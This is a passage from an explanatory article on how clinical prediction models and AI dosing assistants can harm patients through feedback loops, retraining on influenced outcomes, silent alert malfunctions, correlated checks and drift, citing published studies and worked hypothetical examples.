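The vendor trains a model on these records, and the model correctly predicts recovery rates of 80% and 50%. Then the drug runs short, and the hospital reserves the long course for patients whose predicted recovery rate is above 60%. The slow responders, predicted at 50%, get the short course, and 100 of them recover instead of 250.

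Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares the two cases. It adds 1,000 low-risk patients, 10% of whom suffer damage, to the kidney case.

| | AUC before use | AUC during use | Effect on patients |
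|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney warning | 0.70 | 0.62 | 160 fewer with kidney damage |
| Recovery forecast | 0.66 | 0.80 | 150 fewer recoveries |

The score fell for the model that helped patients and rose for the one that harmed them.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof that this effect doesn't depend on the particular numbers used. In the paper's example, a hospital rations radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer by giving it to those with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. Their survival gets worse, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours and makes the model appear to perform as well as before or better.

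The proof covers a simple case in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, and the mix of patients stays the same. In that case, a rise or fall in AUC can show whether the model caused harm, if the old policy is known. If a hospital used to treat everyone, now treats only those with a good outlook, and sees the AUC rise, the patients who lost treatment must be doing worse. If it used to treat no one, now treats those at high risk, and sees the AUC fall, the treatment has helped. In the preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) simulated a range of treatment effects and found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme assumptions. Hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so they can't tell from the change in AUC alone whether a model has harmed patients.

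Another common measure is calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual rates. Checking calibration would have raised doubts about the recovery forecast, since the model predicted that 50% of slow responders would recover and only 20% did. But a vendor who thinks the model was too optimistic will retrain it to predict 20%, and it will then score very well on both measures. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to decide treatment, using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect.

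Retraining can then make the forecast harder to question. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital excludes anyone below 10%. These patients die without ECMO, and the retrained model gives similar patients a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no recent transplant patients on ECMO whose outcomes could show this. In the kidney case, by contrast, treatment resumed once the damage returned.

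A forecast can prevent learning even if it harms no one. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment because of a forecast, the record looks the same whether the patient would have died anyway or treatment could have saved them.

### The 2023 simulation and what followed

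When a model became less accurate, the usual advice in the early 2020s was to retrain it on recent patients. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues tested this advice in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), using a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They ran models on past patients and changed some recorded outcomes as though doctors had heeded a warning and prevented the harm.

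They set the models to catch 90% of bad outcomes and measured specificity, the share of patients without a bad outcome whom a model leaves unflagged.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts death, once, after use | Lost 9–39% of its specificity |
| Building a model that predicts death after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Lost 8–15% of its specificity |
| Using both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

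The 2022 preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* reports that retraining a simulated model once reduced its specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39%. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, false alarms would increase from 560 to 730. This happened even though the simulated doctors had prevented only 5% of the deaths the model correctly predicted.

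Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity at the same 5% rate fell by 20%, from 0.60 to 0.48, rather than by 39%, and performance fluctuated a lot between periods. The researchers also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive, so they changed 1% of those outcomes to deaths. These added deaths among patients who look healthy may explain part of the loss, though the preprint reports that retraining harmed performance even without this assumption.

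In the second scenario, use of the kidney model changed the data later used to train a new model. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also prevents some deaths. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When simulated doctors prevented half of the kidney injuries that the model correctly predicted, the data no longer included 185 of those 404 deaths. The new model's developers then had records of patients who survived despite dangerous test results, but the records didn't show why they survived.

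The third scenario depends more heavily on an assumption. Acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, so the second model's prediction may be out of date. The researchers assumed every such prediction was invalid, although some would still have been right. The 28% is therefore better evidence that hospitals should make new predictions after treatment than that the second model would be wrong that often.

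Later work has qualified these results. Hardt's theory helps explain why a model's performance can stabilize under repeated retraining instead of getting steadily worse. This fits the preprint, where most of the loss came in the first one or two retrainings. Vaid and colleagues measured how well the models predicted, but van Amsterdam and colleagues have since shown that predictive performance and patients' health can move in opposite directions. The later papers rely mainly on theory and constructed examples, so it is unclear how often retraining causes this problem in real hospitals.

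### Approvals and overrides as training data

Prescribers' decisions are poor labels for retraining the assistant. A vendor who distrusts the outcomes could use them instead, counting an approved dose as good and a rejected dose as bad. But a prescriber may reject a dose because it is dangerous, because they always order a little less for elderly patients, or because they misread the screen. They may approve one because it is right or because they have only 45 seconds to review it. About 94% of the rejected doses would be sound at the rejection rates from the Imperial College simulation.

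Retraining the assistant on prescribers' decisions can also teach it their mistaken habits. If most prescribers reduce every elderly patient's dose by 10% because of an outdated guideline, the retrained assistant will recommend the lower dose and they will approve it. The approval rate will rise, and the vendor may report an improvement, even though elderly patients are still getting too little of the drug.

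A careful prescriber can make an unsafe model look safe by correcting its doses. Suppose the model recommends 920 mg for each of 20 patients with retained fluid, when the right dose is 800 mg. One prescriber notices the swelling and changes 18 of the orders to 800 mg. Those 18 patients have drug levels of about 14 mg per litre, which is within range, while the other two reach 16.1.

If the vendor's file contains only the recommended dose and the resulting level, it shows 20 recommendations of 920 mg and 18 good results. A model trained on that file will keep recommending 920 mg. When the prescriber moves to another ward, the next 20 such patients may all get too much.

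If the file also contains the dose each patient received, the same 20 patients provide some of the hospital's most useful data, because they show that 800 mg works and 920 mg does not. The hospital should therefore record the recommended dose, the dose given and the reason for any change separately. The reason is the hardest to collect, because a hurried prescriber may pick the first option on a menu.

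### Physicians who saw the results

Prescribers may not notice a bad model even after seeing many outcomes. In two online experiments by Vinas and colleagues, with 223 physicians in all, physicians struggled to learn that an AI had sorted patients wrongly. Each physician decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients, half labelled "highly sensitive" to a new treatment and half "lowly sensitive", and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

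| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

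In the first experiment, the average physician left about 13 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, compared with three "highly sensitive" ones. With a treatment that raises the recovery rate by 50 percentage points, leaving ten more patients untreated leads to about five fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, physicians believed that an ineffective treatment worked.

The physicians followed the labels, which left them little evidence that could show the labels were wrong. Someone who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients has only three untreated ones for comparison. The physicians' ratings of the treatment for this group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so perhaps many of them didn't consider how many patients would have recovered without it. That can't be the whole explanation, because they rated the treatment lower for the other group, where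 treated patients recovered just as often.

In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues found that physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how often they treated. An earlier study by the same researchers found a similar effect in members of the public, even though it didn't present the labels as an AI's work, so the problem may be trust in labels generally. The physicians reported their own profession through a survey platform, had no patient histories, and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. Hospital prescribers know more about each patient, but they don't see 60 outcomes in a row, each straight after the decision.

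### Recording influence and modelling treatment

The simplest remedy is to record which patients the model influenced. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* (2023), Vaid urges hospitals to start doing this promptly. Balcarcel and colleagues add that knowing how often clinicians follow a model can help explain a fall in its accuracy. If clinicians follow it closely and the predicted harm becomes rarer, the model may be succeeding despite the fall.

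Even with the record, the vendor still has to decide how to handle the influenced patients. Vaid and colleagues tried excluding them and, separately, adding a marker to their data, but neither fully restored performance. Excluding them removes many of the sickest patients, and the models tended to rely too heavily on the marker. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving influenced outcomes less weight and using data from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help with the recovery forecast if some doctors had ignored it.

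A model's influence on treatment is also hard to record. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) note that nobody can state exactly how much a risk score affected a surgeon's decision to operate. A hospital can log that the prescriber saw a warning and gave the treatment, but the prescriber might have given it without the warning.

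A more ambitious remedy is a causal model, which estimates a patient's risk under each possible treatment. For the kidney patients, it would estimate a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. The assistant could then flag patients by their untreated risk or by how much treatment would reduce it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) takes a related approach and estimates what would have happened if the hospital had never introduced the software. Under the paper's assumptions, a vendor can retrain the model to predict this using outcomes from patients treated while the software was in use, without the predictions changing much.

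These methods need data on why some patients were treated and others were not. Suppose treatment halves the risk of damage, and prescribers leave the healthier-looking fifth of the flagged patients untreated. Without treatment, these patients have a risk of 25% and the rest have a risk of 43.75%, so the average is still 40%. The record will show damage in 25% of untreated patients and 21.9% of treated ones. A vendor who compares these two rates will conclude that treatment cuts the risk by only an eighth. The vendor could correct this by adjusting for how ill each patient looked, but only if somebody had recorded that.

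### Patients treated without the model

The vendor could avoid much of this guesswork by retraining on a hold-out group of patients whose clinicians do not see the model's predictions. These patients can still get every treatment, so their outcomes reflect the risk under ordinary care without the model. In the kidney case, if clinicians gave no protective treatment without a warning, the risk in a random tenth of the 1,000 patients would be about 40%, and the retrained model would keep flagging such patients.

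But the 100 patients in the hold-out group would have a 40% risk of kidney damage instead of 24%, which means about 16 more cases every six months. The cycle of treating and not treating is worse, with an average of 80 more cases per period. Halving the hold-out group would halve its harm, but with 50 patients the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the estimate could easily fall below the 30% threshold by chance.

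The ethical objection to a hold-out group is that a doctor should use whatever is known to help the patient in front of them. Randomised trials usually rest on equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues acknowledge that equipoise seldom exists for a hold-out group. If the model helps, the hospital is withholding something useful from those patients, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to use or retrain it. They reply that the group is meant to preserve a benefit for all patients that would otherwise disappear as the model became less accurate. They add that every alternative has ethical drawbacks, including never updating the model.

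Asking for consent respects patients' choices, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, which would bias the retrained model. Holding out whole hospitals or districts gives neighbours the same care, but care then differs between places.

Chislett and colleagues think that whether a hold-out group is defensible depends on what the model predicts. They consider one defensible for a Scottish model that estimates the risk of an emergency admission over the next year, because family doctors have time and other information. They call one a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, for an American model that updates the risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The distinction is sensible, but it makes hold-out groups hardest to justify where a badly retrained model would be most dangerous. The kidney warning is probably closer to the sepsis model, since the hospital would know in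 advance that about 16 people were likely to be harmed.

A hospital can more easily justify withholding a model when it is first introduced and nobody knows whether it works. Wards could start using the model in random order, and the hospital could compare patients treated with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial that randomises caregivers in this way the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the standard to aim for, but warn that they are expensive and can take years, so the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

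A trial that also measured the effect of the protective treatment would help with later retraining. If the hospital knows that treatment halves the risk and that 80% of flagged patients received it, it can recover the untreated risk from the recorded one:

untreated risk = 24% ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 40%

This method needs no permanent hold-out group, but it assumes that prescribers don't choose whom to treat based on how ill patients are, and that the treatment remains equally effective. If a better version of the treatment cuts the risk by 70%, the recorded risk falls to 17.6%, and the old formula gives an untreated risk of 29.3%. The assistant would then stop flagging these patients because their treatment had improved.

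## When automatic monitors miss the failure or hide it

If a hospital can't rely on retraining to correct its dosing assistant, it can add monitors to catch the mistakes. The hypothetical hospital's existing monitor flagged the 920 mg dose only after the patient had received it. Other kinds of monitor can fail in other ways.

| Monitor | What it observes | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
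| Dose-limit and interaction alerts | The order, the drug list and a few facts about the patient | A match with a written rule | Harmful doses within the limits, and drugs the rule does not recognise |
| Patient alarm | One measured quantity, such as blood oxygen | A reading beyond a threshold | Any decline that leaves that quantity normal |
| Drift detector | Inputs, outputs or outcomes for many patients | A statistic that moves too far from its baseline | Single bad doses, and errors in small groups |
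| Second AI reviewer | The patient record and the proposed order | The model's judgement that something is wrong | Facts missing from the record, and errors it shares with the first AI |

Alerts can work from very little information. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes an emergency department in Seoul whose alerts did not use laboratory results. A standard dose would not trigger a dose alert there even if the patient's latest blood test showed failing kidneys.

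### Alerts that stop firing

A failure similar to the hypothetical hospital's outdated drug code occurred at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, can disturb the thyroid, so the hospital had an alert reminding physicians to order a yearly thyroid test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that one of them found the fault by chance in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the alert on test patients and it didn't appear.

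The fault was hard to notice because the number of alerts fell slowly, as new patients replaced old ones. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code and still triggered the alert, and new patients would not have triggered it in their first year anyway. The researchers estimate that the alert should have fired 33,293 times during the fault, but it fired 23,519 times, or 29% less often. The number of patients who missed a reminder is smaller than the number of missing alerts, since one patient can trigger the alert many times.

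The team then plotted the daily count for all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had been failing for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank. The software treated the blank conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. The edit was missing from the manual change log and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

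Faults that produced too many alerts came to light much sooner than faults that suppressed them, because a physician who doesn't get a reminder sees nothing to complain about. After one software upgrade, the system recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, and users complained immediately.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee clinical software at US health organisations. All but two had experienced a malfunction. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 organisations, while only nine respondents had found any through ongoing testing. The respondents answered an invitation on a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are nationally. It probably also undercounts silent malfunctions, since respondents could report only what somebody had noticed.

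Adding a new product to a drug database can also disable an alert. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in rules that mishandled a drug's route. At several organisations, an alert meant to suggest a beta-blocker for certain heart patients did not fire for those using timolol eye drops, because timolol is a beta-blocker, although drops for glaucoma do not treat the heart. Another alert, which suggested medicines to help smokers quit, did not fire for smokers using a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. By contrast, physicians exposed false alerts about cyclosporine eye drops by typing complaints when they dismissed the alerts.

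An alert can also go wrong when neither its rule nor its data has changed. At the Mayo Clinic, staff began dismissing an alert about infection precautions much more often in April 2023. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. The clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at about that time, so the alert no longer fitted how people worked.

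### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

A working alert protects the patient only if somebody acts on it. Of roughly 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Frequent overrides may mean that clinicians are ignoring good warnings or that the warnings are bad, and the only way to find out which is to review the patients' records.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports such a review at the Seoul hospital. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged 382 alerts and the physicians' responses to them.

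| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Inappropriate alert (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The physicians responded appropriately 92.4% of the time, slightly less often than if they had ignored every alert, which would have been right in 354 of the 382 cases, or 92.7%. They did distinguish between good and bad alerts to some extent, since they heeded 13 of the 28 good ones and very few of the others, but they wrongly dismissed more than half of the good ones.

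The researchers chose alerts that physicians often overrode, so the share of good alerts across the whole system may be higher than 7.3%. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases. The researchers also found that some physicians cancelled an order after an alert and then entered it again within 48 hours. A computer log would count this as a success for the alert, which casts doubt on studies that rely on logs alone.

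*Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* (Grissinger, 2015) cites a study in which 68.2% of overridden drug-interaction alerts were appropriate to override. However, only 35.5% of physicians who justified one of these overrides by promising to monitor the patient did so. The other patients went without the precaution that made the override reasonable.

Evidence of harm from overrides is limited. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no harmful drug reactions after 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that patients should not take together. With so few cases, the true rate of such reactions could still be as high as about 7%.

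Removing unhelpful alerts can also remove useful ones. One organisation in the 2022 series had switched off duplicate-drug alerts for drugs given by different routes. That makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also suppressed the warning for patients who were taking one anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) by mouth and another by injection.

### Two checks and one wrong weight

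A hospital might hope that a second check will catch whatever the first one misses. If a prescriber and a monitor each miss 10% of unsafe doses, multiplying the two rates suggests that only 1% get past both. This is correct only if the misses are independent. In general:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if a miss by one check doesn't affect the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 if both always miss the same doses. With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both checks miss an unsafe dose is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Of 1,000 unsafe doses, 55 get past both checks, compared with 10 if the misses were uncorrelated. If the prescriber misses an unsafe dose, the monitor has a 55% chance of missing it too.

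A shared input can produce an even higher correlation. In the earlier example, prescribers missed 6.5 of the month's 20 unsafe recommendations (32.5%): 10% of the 15 with visible mistakes and all five that came from a wrong weight. Suppose a second check uses the same weight and misses the same share of each kind. Multiplying the two overall miss rates suggests that 2.1 unsafe doses would get past both checks. The actual figure is 5.15: 0.15 with visible mistakes and all five with the wrong weight. This is a correlation of about 0.69.

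A third check of the same kind would reduce the 5.15 only to 5.02. A nurse who looks at the patient and misses half of all errors, whatever their cause, would reduce it to 2.6. The nurse is a much worse checker by the usual measure, but helps more because the nurse's check does not depend on the recorded weight.

Checks can also fail together because people treat warnings in the same way. Grissinger analysed 583 Pennsylvania reports of medication errors involving overrides. Seventy involved order-entry systems, and in 13 of those a prescriber and a pharmacist both overrode the same type of alert. A correlation can't be calculated from these figures because the reports leave out the orders that the second person stopped.

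In one report, a pharmacist typed a patient's weight into the dose field for heparin, an anticoagulant. The order became 74 units per kilogram per hour instead of 13, and the patient received 5,476 units in an hour instead of 962. The dose alert fired correctly, but the pharmacist overrode it. The infusion pump also correctly raised an alert when the nurse tried to load the order automatically, so the nurse programmed the pump by hand.

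### Normal oxygen and slow breathing

A monitor can also miss a problem because another treatment corrects the quantity it measures. In this hypothetical case (the numbers are not clinical guidance), a patient is taking an opioid, which can slow breathing, for pain after surgery. The patient also gets extra oxygen through a tube under the nose, which raises the share of oxygen in each breath from 21% to 30%. A finger clip measures oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, and an alarm sounds if it falls below 90%.

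At 14:00 the patient takes 14 breaths a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 98%. By 15:00 the rate has fallen to eight breaths a minute, but saturation is still 96% and the alarm is silent. The dosing assistant uses saturation as its safety check and recommends another dose of the opioid. The prescriber looks at the 96% and approves the dose.

Slow breathing removes less carbon dioxide. If each breath stays the same size, the pressure of carbon dioxide in the lungs rises from 40 to 40 × 14/8 = 70 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The extra carbon dioxide leaves less room for oxygen. At sea level, a standard approximation is:

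oxygen pressure = 713 × share of oxygen in each breath − 1.25 × carbon dioxide pressure

| | 14 breaths a minute | 8 breaths a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide pressure | 40 mmHg | 70 mmHg |
| Oxygen pressure, ordinary air | 100 mmHg | 62 mmHg |
| Oxygen pressure, 30% oxygen | 164 mmHg | 126 mmHg |

Haemoglobin is almost saturated at any oxygen pressure above about 100 mmHg, so the fall from 164 to 126 hardly changes the saturation. On ordinary air, the fall to 62 would probably have set off the alarm, especially as carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, which reduces the oxygen haemoglobin can hold. According to *Patterns of unexpected in-hospital deaths*, the first sign of trouble in patients on oxygen is often that nobody can wake them.

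Experiments support this account. Wen and Fu (2026), in *Postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression monitoring in the context of supplemental oxygen*, describe a trial in which researchers halved how much air anaesthetised patients breathed. Saturation fell in patients on ordinary air but not in those on 25% or 30% oxygen. According to *Respiratory depression in the post-anesthesia care unit*, saturation stayed above 95% in the patients on extra oxygen while their carbon dioxide rose dramatically. A randomised comparison in the recovery room found that saturation dropped too low in 2.3% of patients on oxygen and 9.0% of those on ordinary air. A hospital that judged breathing by saturation alone could wrongly conclude that the patients on oxygen were breathing better.

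The same pattern appears on ordinary wards. Doufas, Laporta and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence of postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression episodes*, analysed continuous recordings from 202 surgical patients whose nurses could not see the readings. While patients were on oxygen, long pauses in breathing were 2.8 times as frequent and episodes of very slow breathing 3.0 times as frequent, but episodes of low saturation were no more common. Staff may have given oxygen to the patients who were already breathing worst, so the study can't show that oxygen caused the pauses. In Wen and Fu's view, there is stronger evidence that oxygen delays the warning than that it makes breathing worse.

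Even a nurse who visits the patient may miss the problem. In *Understanding Heroin Overdose*, a study of people injecting pharmaceutical heroin, talking to patients during long pauses in breathing made them start breathing again. A nurse who wakes the hypothetical patient to ask about pain may therefore count a normal breathing rate and record a high pain score, and both would support another dose.

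The hospital could instead use capnography, which measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, but with some tube designs the oxygen flow can dilute the sample. Continuous monitoring also finds many abnormalities. When researchers monitored both capnography and oxygen saturation in 1,335 ward patients taking opioids, 46% had at least one episode that met the study's definition of depressed breathing, though these episodes were not necessarily dangerous. If every episode set off an alarm, nurses might soon start ignoring the alarms.

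Machine learning has not solved this yet. Wen and Fu found five studies of models that interpret breathing signals, and none included changes in oxygen treatment as an input. For now, the dosing assistant could display the breathing rate and oxygen flow next to the saturation, and stop treating 96% on extra oxygen as equivalent to 96% on ordinary air.

Withholding extra oxygen would restore the early warning, so APSF (2004), a newsletter on anaesthesia safety, suggested that people without anaesthesia training who sedate patients should let them breathe ordinary air. That may be sensible for a healthy patient having a short procedure, but Wen and Fu stress that patients who need oxygen should still get it.

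### A language model as the second reviewer

A second AI could look for problems that nobody has written a rule for. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on real patient records from England's National Health Service (NHS). The model reviewed patients' existing medicines, a slightly different task from checking a new order.

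The researchers selected 300 patients from a database of 2.1 million adults: 100 whose prescriptions matched known warning signs, 100 similar patients without those signs, and 100 others, half of whom the model had flagged. They excluded 23 because of poor data, which left 277. The model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had no access to a drug reference or free-text notes. An experienced clinician judged its findings.

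| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Flag patients who have a problem | 206 of 206 |
| Leave patients without a problem unflagged | 59 of 71 |
| Identify every problem in a flagged patient correctly | 121 of 206 |
| Propose the right action once every problem is identified | 71 of 121 |

The model was completely correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), but for only 71 of the 206 who had a problem (34%).

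The first two rows matter most for a monitor that only has to call for human help, since it may not need to propose the right action. But three-quarters of these patients had a problem, compared with 2% of the dosing assistant's recommendations. If the model's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would flag all 20 unsafe recommendations in 1,000, along with about 166 sound ones. Only 11% of its warnings would be correct, not much better than the alerts that physicians in Seoul had learned to dismiss.

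The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident when information was missing | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without consulting a specialist |
| Applied a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped |
| Misunderstood how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of one tablet as a duplicate when the patient needed both to make up the dose |
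| Got a fact wrong | 25 | Giving the wrong ingredients for a brand of heart medicine |
| Chose an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so access to a drug reference would not prevent most of them. The clinician thought that 92% of the failures would cause mild harm or none if somebody followed the advice, and that one failure could cause severe harm. The researchers had told the model to be decisive, which may have made it overconfident. Current models are much stronger and would probably make fewer of these mistakes, except where the record lacks the deciding fact, such as a patient's choice of comfort over long-term treatment.

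### Detecting a model that has become less accurate

Alerts and second reviewers examine one order at a time, so the informatics team has to compare many patients over time to find out whether the dosing assistant has got worse. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews the methods for doing this and distinguishes three kinds of change. The mix of patients can change, as when a hospital starts treating younger people. The outcome can become more or less common, as in an outbreak. The relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome can also change, so that the same inputs call for a different answer.

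Some detectors compare the model's recent inputs with older ones. They can raise an alarm early because they don't have to wait for patient outcomes. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, takes a single measurement, such as weight, and calculates the share of patients below each value in each period. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two periods' shares at any value is unlikely to be due to chance.

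Such tests easily miss small groups. Suppose the hospital treats 500 patients a month and a new fluid policy adds 12 kg to ten of them. Changing the weights of 2% of the patients can create a gap of at most two percentage points, but with 500 patients the test raises an alarm only at a gap of about six. All ten patients could get an overdose without an alarm. Comparing inputs also fails when the relationship between the inputs and the right dose changes. If a new version of the antibiotic leaves the blood more slowly, patients' weights and creatinine results look the same as before, even though the right dose is now lower.

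Other detectors track the model's outputs, such as the average recommended dose, or compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. Comparing predictions with outcomes measures accuracy most directly, but the team has to wait for the outcomes, and treatment may have changed them. The choice of measure also matters. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of models that predict kidney injury, in which the models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but the predicted percentages became less accurate. A team that tracked only the ranking would have missed this decline.

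Adding up small deviations, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum), makes gradual decline easier to detect. Suppose the average drug level is normally 11 mg per litre, and a retrained model raises it to 11.5. The detector subtracts 0.2 from each monthly deviation to allow for noise and adds the remaining 0.3 to a running total. If the alarm threshold is 1.5, the total passes it in the sixth month, when the vendor is about to retrain the model again. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. The warning could also come later if evening prescribers kept correcting the high levels, since this would bring the average back towards 11.

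Language models are also difficult to monitor because their answers can vary even when nothing has changed. When Normand and colleagues reran their unchanged model on patients it had not flagged, it flagged 37% of them. Guan and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them months later, and they treat this as a sign of drift. A hospital therefore also has to repeat its test questions on the same day to learn how much of such a difference is ordinary variation.

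### Whether monitors make clinicians check less

A prescriber who knows that a monitor will check every dose may look less carefully. Suppose the prescriber misses 10% of unsafe doses when working alone, and the hospital adds a monitor that misses 20%. If the misses are independent, the prescriber's miss rate would have to rise to 50% before the monitor's benefit disappeared, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, a rise to about 15% would be enough.

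None of these studies measured how carefully clinicians checked with and without a monitor, but there is an indirect clue in the NHS evaluation, where the clinician saw the model's findings before making a judgement. The two agreed on whether a patient had a problem in 95.7% of cases. Normand and colleagues calculated that the model would agree with itself in only 87.8% of cases if they ran it again, and concluded that seeing the output had raised the clinician's agreement by at least 7.9 percentage points.

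This conclusion is too strong. If the model were right 93.5% of the time and made errors at random on each run, two runs would agree 0.935² + 0.065² = 87.8% of the time. An unbiased clinician could therefore agree with it in 93.5% of cases, and the remaining gap of about two points could easily be chance. Still, the clinician never found a problem in a patient the model had cleared. The model may have been very sensitive, or the clinician may have checked those patients less carefully, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which.

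The amiodarone fault could have provided better evidence. If physicians had come to depend on the reminder, they should have ordered fewer thyroid tests for new patients after it stopped. Wright and colleagues counted the missing alerts but did not measure whether testing fell.

### Making checks independent

To be independent, a second check needs a different source of information, such as a carbon dioxide reading for the patient on oxygen; buying it from a different company is not enough. A human reviewer should reach a judgement before seeing the first check's result. Someone other than the hurried prescriber should also receive the most serious alerts, because a prescriber with no time to review the dose may not read the warning in time.

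The hospital can test whether the two checks miss errors independently by running fictitious patients' orders with known errors through both. With 100 such orders and a miss rate of 10% for each check, about one order should get past both if the misses are independent, compared with five or six if their correlation is 0.5. If four or more get past both, the checks are probably not independent. But the test orders must include errors such as a misleading weight, because almost any two checks would look independent if all the errors were obvious.

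Fictitious patients can also reveal alerts that have stopped firing, as they did for amiodarone. In 2016, Wright and colleagues recommended that someone who did not build the rules test both old and new ones in the live system after every change. A hospital could run such tests automatically every night, but they would catch the timolol fault only if one of the fictitious heart patients was using eye drops.

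## When staff and software act on each other's work without coordination

The people and programs treating a patient keep changing each other's work, and this can go wrong even when all of them follow their instructions. Two of them may make the same correction, or each may leave a check to the other, so that nobody does it. One department may also make a change that helps its own patients but causes problems for another department's. A nightly test with fictitious patients may miss these failures, because it can show whether an alert still fires but not what a pharmacist does to the dose afterwards.

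### The same correction made twice

In this hypothetical case (the numbers are invented and are not clinical guidance), patients with healthy kidneys get 1,000 mg of a drug every 12 hours, which keeps the average blood level at 12 mg per litre. The level should stay between 8 and 18. The kidneys remove the drug, so the level rises if they work less well:

average level = 12 × (dose ÷ 1,000) ÷ kidney function as a share of normal

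The next patient's kidneys work half as well as normal.

1. The dosing assistant reads the kidney result and halves the standard dose to 500 mg.
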